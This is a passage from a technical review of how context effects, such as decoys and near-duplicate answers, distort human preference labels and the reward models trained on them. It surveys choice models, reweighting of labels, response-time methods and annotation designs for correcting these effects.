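A label resembling the wrong answer took probability from it and moved the log odds towards the correct answer by 0.10, enough to turn an even split into 52.5% to 47.5%. The direction matched a similarity effect, whereas an attraction effect would have moved the log odds towards the wrong answer. When the extra label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, although strict independence predicts a fall to about 49%. Reading the labels jointly thus avoided most of the vote-splitting that equal copies cause.

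In that study, asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost eliminated the dependence on the set of labels, but its accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. The task had correct answers and the extra labels were not inferior copies, so the result doesn't show how a joint reward model would respond to a decoy among written answers.

Studies of language models used as judges provide some further evidence that comparison can introduce bias. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that such judges favoured wordy and authoritative answers more when comparing two answers than when assessing each alone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that distracting features, such as an assertive tone, reversed pairwise verdicts more often than verdicts based on separate scores. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), cues that direct attention to quality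 or price changed the product choices of 12 language models in the same direction as people's, and larger or reasoning models were not reliably less affected. A joint reward model built from such a language model could add its own context effects to those in the labels.

If Yang and colleagues' model did learn an attraction effect, the reward for a response would depend on what else the policy wrote. They used the model in a training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. A good long answer could then get a higher reward because the policy had also produced a worse long one. The model would match the raters' behaviour more closely than a single-response model does, but that would help only if the behaviour were worth reproducing.

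### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed and random errors of judgement. When a reward model scores one response at a time, the other responses the rater saw also fit this definition.

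They prove that Bradley-Terry training combines hidden contexts according to the Borda count, the voting rule that put red ahead of blue in the example with colours. Here the count is a response's average probability of beating the others, with every hidden context weighted by how often it occurs. The learned scores put the responses in exactly this order. The proof rests on a condition that holds at the minimum of the loss. Without regularisation, it requires for every response a that

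Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over the other responses c, and p(a, c) is the actual probability that a beats c. In other words, the model's predicted wins for a response must add up to its actual wins. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins against every rival, so a response with more actual wins needs a higher score.

The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear, that labels are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Real datasets meet none of these conditions exactly. When some pairs are much more common than others, the learned order can differ from the Borda order, because a response's score then depends more on the responses it is compared with most often.

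The sum over rivals also lets unbiased comparisons dilute a decoy's influence. Suppose decoys lead raters to choose A over B 61.4% of the time, but A and B each beat a third response, C, 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, A's lead over B falls from 0.46 to about 0.32. A stays ahead because it still has the higher Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare this with expected utility, the average value of a response over all hidden contexts. In one example, a chatbot advises students about college. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the minority who need the grant benefit greatly from reading about it. Mentioning the grant has higher expected utility, but preference training favours leaving it out because each label records only which response won, not how much the choice mattered.

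The learned ranking matches the order of expected utilities when the variation from hidden context is independent and follows the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. Decoys could come close to meeting this condition if they appear at random beside all styles, but not if they favour one style. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the order of expected utilities, even with unlimited labels.

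An experiment with Anthropic's public preference data shows that hidden context can affect how a reward model scores responses. Some raters had judged which response was more helpful, and others which was less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of a safe answer and a harmful one that a manipulative prompt had elicited. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts. A model trained on both kinds of label, without markers to distinguish them, did so for 25%. But the model trained on both was much better at assessing helpfulness.

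Even a method that recovered expected utility would not remove a decoy's influence. If a decoy makes A seem better on 80% of screens and B seem better on the other 20%, A's average value across those screens is higher. Calling the learned gap between A and B an error requires a reason to disregard the value the decoy added, which depends on what counts as a genuine preference.

### What would make a preference genuine

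On one view, people have stable values and make mistakes in acting on them. Siththaranjan and colleagues express this as a fixed utility for each response plus random noise, which is Thurstone's model of choice. Preferences are also fixed in the computationally rational account. On this view, A and B in the averaging example are equally good, so the correct reward gap between them is zero and a gap of 0.46 is a measurement error.

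The psychologist Paul Slovic argued instead that people often construct preferences while they are answering. A rater may have no settled view of whether thoroughness is worth an extra page until they compare two answers that differ in this way. In that case, the .69 and the .31 may both describe real preferences formed in different settings, and no fact about A and B alone determines which is right.

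Developers would then have to decide which setting matters. A pair without a decoy may not be neutral, because a chatbot's user usually reads one answer with nothing beside it. If preferences depend on the comparison, even a perfectly collected pairwise label comes from a situation that most users are not in.

A more demanding standard counts only preferences that people would endorse on reflection. Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman's point that people have preferences about their own preferences. Xing likewise defines the reward a developer should want by the rater's judgement after full deliberation. A rater who learned that they chose A because of a worse copy of it might reject that choice. But the copy might have drawn their attention to a safety warning that A included and B lacked, and they could reasonably stand by a choice made for that reason. Under this standard, some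 context effects are errors and others improve judgement.

Asking raters to explain their choices would not reliably tell these apart. In Wu's experiment for *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. People can evidently give sincere reasons for a preference they never expressed. The swaps were hard to notice because the page no longer showed the two answers side by side, so the result doesn't show that the original choices were meaningless.

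### Whether the labels express preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels are non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding any opinion. They looked for these in two public datasets in which people had rated similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is.

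Two ratings counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to a paraphrase of that request.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were identical, and sorted them by probable cause. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, mostly reactions to trivial exchanges, and 32% to be preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages apply only to the 44 inconsistent cases, not to preference labels in general.

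Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistency may not be as harmless as random noise could be. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent raters are not necessarily more accurate, because someone who gives every alarming prompt the maximum rating will be consistent whether or not the ratings are sensible. Such raters could account for part of the 13-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing highly inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

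The simplest alternative explanation for the inconsistencies is that raters were careless. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with wording and content. They also accept that many labels reflect stable preferences, particularly when one response is clearly better. Their evidence comes from ratings of single items, so it applies less to choices between two answers, where raters see both and the question is often easier.

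If a rater chooses A over B 75% of the time because legitimate considerations come to mind in varying order, Ghafouri and colleagues regard the result as a weak preference that developers can reasonably use. But they object to training on variation that follows the wording or the order of presentation. A decoy that favours one style would produce the kind of variation they object to, even among raters who have real opinions and apply them carefully.

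## Detecting and correcting context effects in preference data

Researchers could test whether decoys affect a reward model by having people judge the same two answers with and without a decoy, training a reward model on each set of labels, and comparing the scores. Correcting an effect is harder because most training files don't record which other answers a rater saw. The methods proposed so far change the formula that turns choices into scores, the weight of each label, or the rater's task, but none targets decoys among long written answers.

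### An experiment with written decoys

Suppose researchers collect several hundred prompts, each with a long answer A and a short answer B that raters like about equally. They make a slightly worse copy of each answer, D_A and D_B, by repeating a paragraph or leaving out a step. One group of raters sees only A and B, a second also sees D_A, and a third sees A, B and D_B. Half of each group must decide within a few seconds of reading the answers, and the other half must think for at least a minute. Every rater ranks all the answers they see, so that the ranking compares A with B even when the rater likes the copy best.

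| Explanation | A's share against B with D_A | A's share against B with D_B | With more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDFT | higher than in the pair | lower than in the pair | shifts grow |
| Rational use of noisy information | higher | lower | shifts may shrink |
| Repulsion | lower | higher | no clear prediction |
| Fixed tastes | unchanged | unchanged | no shift at either speed |

The time limits cannot distinguish inhibition from several rival models, which also predict that the shifts grow with decision time. Adding a group that also sees a worse version of A would test inhibition more directly.

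The experiment does not need to be large if the effect is as strong as it was in 1982. With a 9-point shift in each direction, A would be preferred 59% of the time with D_A and 41% with D_B. About 120 independent rankings per group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 3-point shift would take about 1,100 per group. Rankings of the same answers tend to agree, so researchers should spread them over many prompts.

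To give the reward models a consistent pattern to learn, one training set would include a copy of the long answer on every screen, and another would include a copy of the short one. Researchers should train only on the comparisons between A and B, so that the copies' own losses do not affect the scores. With a 9-point effect, the first reward model would score long answers about 0.36 higher than short ones on average, and the second would score them about 0.36 lower. A third model, trained on labels collected with only A and B on screen, would provide a baseline for checking whether either copy had shifted the scores.

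No published study appears to have tested whether replacing a third response changes how human raters compare two other answers from a language model. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* describes the nearest test, in which LLaMA 3 models judged responses from a public dataset called UltraFeedback. It reports that replacing the third response can change the models' verdict on the other two, but people may behave differently.

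Other work with models gives reasons not to substitute them for people here. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), decoys shifted language models' choices between job candidates, and the size of the shift depended on the decoy's qualifications. GPT-4 showed no attraction effect for mechanical engineers in the first experiment, and the researchers connect this result to the decoy's position. An experiment with only one kind of flawed copy could therefore miss an effect.

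*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* also suggests that models often show the same context effects as people, but for different reasons. Only a quarter of the model-cue combinations showed the change in sensitivity to price and quality that the theory of human choice predicts. Items earlier in the prompt also shifted answers to a neutral question. Replacing human raters with models would therefore leave some kind of context effect in the labels, and measuring it in models would not show how large it is in people.

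### Choice models that include the other options

In *LESS is More* (2020), Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction for similar options in robots that learn from people's demonstrations. In their choice model, similar options share their weight instead of each counting in full. In the pet example, "cat" and "feline" would each count as half an option, so "dog" would keep its half of the choices. But the same rule makes a decoy's influence worse. If D counts as a full copy of A in the kettle example, A's weight is halved, and the fitted lead that explains A's 65% share rises from 0.62 to 1.31.

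Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, let each option raise or lower the value of every other. Their context-dependent utility model gives option x in choice set C the probability

P(x | C) = exp(Σ u(x, z)) / Σ exp(Σ u(y, z))

where each inner sum runs over the other options in the set, and u(x, z) is the push or pull that z exerts on x. For the decoy experiment, this implies

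log odds of A over B with D − log odds of A over B alone = u(A, D) − u(B, D)

In the kettle example, where D raises A's share from 45% to 65%, the difference is 0.82. Calculating it requires labels from both the pair and the set of three. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size cannot identify all of the model's parameters. If people choose among three options 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, strict independence implies that the first beats the second eight times out of nine when only those two are offered, but the context-dependent model allows any split between them. Without further assumptions, Community Alignment has the same problem, because every choice in it is from four responses.

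The model assumes that the influences of the other options add up. Seshadri and colleagues found strong evidence against independence in tests on how people in the San Francisco area travel to work and to the shops. Commuters choose repeatedly from the same few options, but a written answer may appear on only one screen. The full model has n(n − 1) − 1 parameters for n options, or nearly a million for 1,000 answers, so it cannot be used for text without some way to generalise from one answer to another.

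Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, generalise by describing each option with features. Their linear context logit starts from a softmax in which an option's score is a weighted sum of its features, and lets the weights depend on the set:

weights in set C = θ + G × (average features of the options in C)

Here θ holds the basic weights, and the matrix G determines how much the average of one feature changes the weight of another. For example, diners might care more about the wine list when the restaurants on offer are expensive. For written answers, a feature might be length or the number of factual errors.

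In the car example, suppose a higher average on either attribute raises that attribute's weight at a rate g. Adding the decoy D lowers average economy from 2 to 1.5 and raises average quality from 2 to 2.17. This gives quality more weight and increases A's lead over B by 1.33g, which is an attraction effect. Adding the good rival A′ moves the averages in the same directions and increases A's lead by 1.57g, but the similarity effect requires the lead to fall. A negative g produces the similarity effect but reverses the attraction effect. If B has a decoy and a rival that mirror A's, no matrix G produces both effects for both A and B.

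Another problem with using the model to correct a reward is that θ describes preferences in a set whose average features are all zero, and the zero point of each feature is a convention. Measuring length relative to 200 words instead of 800 changes θ without changing any predicted choice. A developer who wants a context-free score therefore still has to decide which context to treat as normal.

Second, real choice sets are not random. Tomlinson and Benson found that people chose more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had high star ratings, but they caution that such findings are correlations. People looking for luxury may have searched for better hotels. Similarly, prompts that ask for detail produce sets of long answers, and raters have good reason to prefer length for those prompts. The model could misclassify this preference as a context effect. Its tests covered choices such as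 sushi, hotels and cars, but not written responses.

*DeepHalo* is more flexible because it does not require the influences to be linear. It turns each option's features into a list of numbers, averages these lists over the set, and uses the average to adjust each option separately. One round of adjustment captures how single options affect one another, as in a decoy effect, and a second round can capture how two options jointly affect a third, as in a compromise effect.

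On 81,086 journeys in London, DeepHalo's average loss per choice (lower is better) was 0.643, compared with 0.864 for the plain softmax and 0.698 for an extended version of the linear context logit. RUMnet, a neural model that leaves out context effects, reached 0.683, which is about four fifths of DeepHalo's improvement over the softmax. A better fit from a flexible model is weak evidence that people's choices depend on context, because the flexibility also helps in other ways.

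DeepHalo needs a feature vector for each option. A reward model's internal representation of an answer could serve as one, but the DeepHalo experiments used travel and hotel data, not text.

### A cognitive model that is fast enough to fit

The models above learn context effects from data without assuming why they occur. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from coauthor Howes's computationally rational account of these effects. In that account, people choose the option with the highest expected utility, which they work out from noisy estimates of each option's utility and noisy comparisons of the options' attributes. De Peuter and colleagues give the utility function adjustable weights, w, so that a developer can infer the function from people's choices.

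A developer sees only the options and the choice. To calculate how likely a choice was, the developer would have to average over every set of observations the person might have made. For each set, the expected utility depends on every set of options that could have produced those observations. An exact calculation is impractical, so De Peuter and colleagues train two neural networks to approximate it.

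Two networks are trained on simulated people, options and noisy observations, so the true utilities are known. The first network learns to predict the utilities from the observations. Because it minimises squared error, its best possible prediction is the expected utility on which the person's choice depends. The second network receives the options, the weights and the noise levels, but not the observations. It learns to predict how often the first network will give each option the highest expected utility.

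This second network is the surrogate, a fast replacement for the full calculation. The researchers can then adjust w and the noise levels to maximize the probability that the surrogate assigns to real people's choices. They also built a combined model whose weights shift with the average features of the set, as in the linear context logit.

The table shows how well each model predicted choices it was not trained on, measured by negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

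| Choices | Bradley-Terry | Linear context logit | Surrogate | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, in threes | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts, in pairs | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars, in sixes | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Houses to rent, in threes | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model did best or tied for best on three of the four datasets. The surrogate alone did worse than the linear context logit on voting districts, and both new models did worse than the logit on cars. De Peuter and colleagues attribute the car result to a shortage of training data. They could not generate realistic new sets of cars, so the first network learned only from the sets in the original survey. Written answers could pose the same problem, since someone would have to specify which combinations of features are realistic.

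The gains are also small for any single choice. For voting districts, where people picked the more compact of two shapes, Bradley-Terry gave the actual choice a typical probability of 53%, and the combined model gave it 54%. No third district was on the screen, so a decoy cannot explain the improvement. It fits better with the idea that attributes change in importance from pair to pair.

A model that predicts choices well may not recover the preferences behind them. The district data allow a separate check of this, because small groups of people had also ranked six sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues compared these rankings with the order implied by each model's fitted utilities, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

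| Model | Agreement with rankings | Without restrictions on the context parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.16 | |
| Linear context logit | 0.29 | −0.36 |
| Surrogate | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| Combined model | 0.53 | −0.04 |

The surrogate recovered the rankings far better than the linear context logit, although it was worse at predicting choices. Its advantage on rankings depended on restricting how much of the data the context parameters could explain, and the researchers tuned those restrictions on one of the six rankings used in the check. Without the restrictions, all three context models did worse than Bradley-Terry. The researchers suspect that participants disagreed about compactness and that the models fit this disagreement with the wrong parameters. Preference labels for language models usually come from many raters too, so an unrestricted context model could do more harm than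 the bias it was meant to remove.

De Peuter and colleagues suggest that their model could be applied to language-model responses once someone had described each response by its features. They note that this would leave out how raters read and interpret the text. The surrogate also handles only one set size, so a dataset that mixes pairs with sets of four would need two surrogates.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

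A developer can also keep the Bradley-Terry formula and let unreliable labels count for less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, multiply the score difference in each comparison by a reliability β, which is usually the same for every label. They calculate it separately for each one:

β = σ(k × (t − D))

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, t is a threshold and k sets how sharply reliability falls around it. With invented settings of k = 10 and t = 0.5, a label with D at 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D at 0.9 gets 0.02. The estimate concerns the response the rater chose. If a question invites a mistake but the rater avoids it, the label therefore keeps its full influence.

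The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first piece of information. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, a language model trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, while one trained with a separate β for each label gave it 67.6% of the time. Before this training, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

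Success depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct judges that were consistently wrong.

Decoy effects would be much harder to recognise than biased answers, because the flaw in a biased answer is visible in the answer, whereas a decoy can lead a rater to choose a good response. If a decoy D raises A's share from 50% to 59%, about 9 of every 59 choices of A are due to D, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 50. Even an ideal judge that saw the whole screen could only give each choice of A a probability of about 15% of being due to D.

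A developer who had measured the effect could still correct it on average. Giving each choice of A a β of 0.69 and each choice of B a β of 1 would bring the learned gap back to zero, because 0.69 × 59 is about 41. Finding the correct value would require an experiment like the one above, and it could differ between kinds of answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's stated choices risks paternalism. That risk is greater for decoys than for errors of logic, because with a decoy there may be no settled view of which answer the rater should have preferred.

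### Using response times

Response times could show how strongly a rater preferred an answer. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use the drift-diffusion model, in which preference drifts towards the better option, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. With choices coded as +1 and −1, and their units for noise and threshold, they show that

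difference in reward = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

They aimed to predict new people's preferences, not to remove context effects. One test used 42 people's choices between pairs of snack foods. Given 16 choices by people outside the training group, a small language model correctly predicted 63.1% of their further choices without response times and 70.5% with them.

The ratio of average choice to average time could also help with pairs that differ in similarity. If the threshold is the same for every pair and preferences do not fade, this ratio depends on the average gain per step but not on the size of the fluctuations. The two comparisons with car R gave A a huge lead over B under Bradley-Terry. With a threshold of 20 and MDFT's figures for the gains and fluctuations, a buyer would choose A over R almost always, after about 59 steps on average, and B over R 64% of the time,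 after about 21 steps.

The ratio is 1/59 (0.017) for A and 0.27/21 (0.013) for B. The gap of 0.004 matches what a direct comparison of A and B would give, so the distortion disappears. The method needs averages over many choices, so a single slow choice remains ambiguous. With memory at .94, as in the 2001 parameters, the correction would be only approximate.

Using response times would not remove a decoy's influence. If a decoy D makes option A seem better, preference drifts towards A faster, and the ratio accurately measures that faster drift.

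Long answers also make response times harder to interpret, because raters spend most of the recorded time reading. Suppose raters take 3 seconds to decide in each of two pairs, but need 20 seconds to read the first pair and 180 to read the second. Unless the developer subtracts the reading time, the preference in the second pair will look about eight times weaker. Sun and colleagues note that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice, and they did not test the method on written responses.

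### Changing what raters see and do

If a reward model's assumptions do not fit people's choices, developers can try to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid, where coins added points and moves subtracted them. A reward model can assume that people prefer the route that has collected more points, or that they prefer the route with better decisions, even if those decisions have not yet led to more points.

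For both assumptions, showing people the relevant figure for each route brought their choices closer to what the assumption predicts. This was a proof of concept, since developers do not normally know the true reward. Training people to calculate the figure themselves also worked for both assumptions, with 10 people in each group. When people then moved to a different game, the training still affected choices based on points but not those based on good decisions. The researchers suspect that the harder calculation had tired participants.

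Changing only the question had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards the first assumption, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, one question moved people significantly towards an assumption it was not meant to encourage. Developers who tell raters to ignore the other answers on the screen should therefore check whether the instruction works. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not study decoys or text, and their participants had learned a scoring system, which essay raters do not have.

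Scoring each answer on its own screen removes the decoy, though answers on earlier screens may still affect the score. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found that when language models were the judges, distracting features reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. With separate scores, however, raters may use the scale differently from one another, and small differences in quality can disappear when both answers get the same number.

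Developers who want to keep larger choice sets can control which answers appear together. For any two answers, half of the raters could see a third answer that resembles the first, and the other half could see one that resembles the second. Decoy effects of equal size would then largely cancel. They would not if the third answer were sampled at random from a model that usually writes long answers, because it would tend to resemble the longer of the two.

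Removing near-copies addresses both vote-splitting and decoys, and Seed1.5-VL's developers already filter similar responses before annotation. But every simple measure of text similarity makes mistakes. A filter based on shared words would miss two answers that make the same points in different language, and it would discard one of two calculations that differ only in the digit that makes one of them correct. Comparing such calculations teaches a reward model to recognize errors, so developers could show annotators near-copies as separate pairs instead of discarding them.

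No experiment described here has tested whether balancing third answers or removing near-copies corrects context effects in preference labels. Developers could run a small check for these effects during ordinary data collection by saving every answer shown on each screen and giving some pairs to new raters with a different third answer or none. If the preference within each pair stayed the same whatever else was on the screen, no correction would be needed. *Aligning to Illusions* points out that the standard method implicitly assumes this, which is why it can rely on a single annotation per pair.
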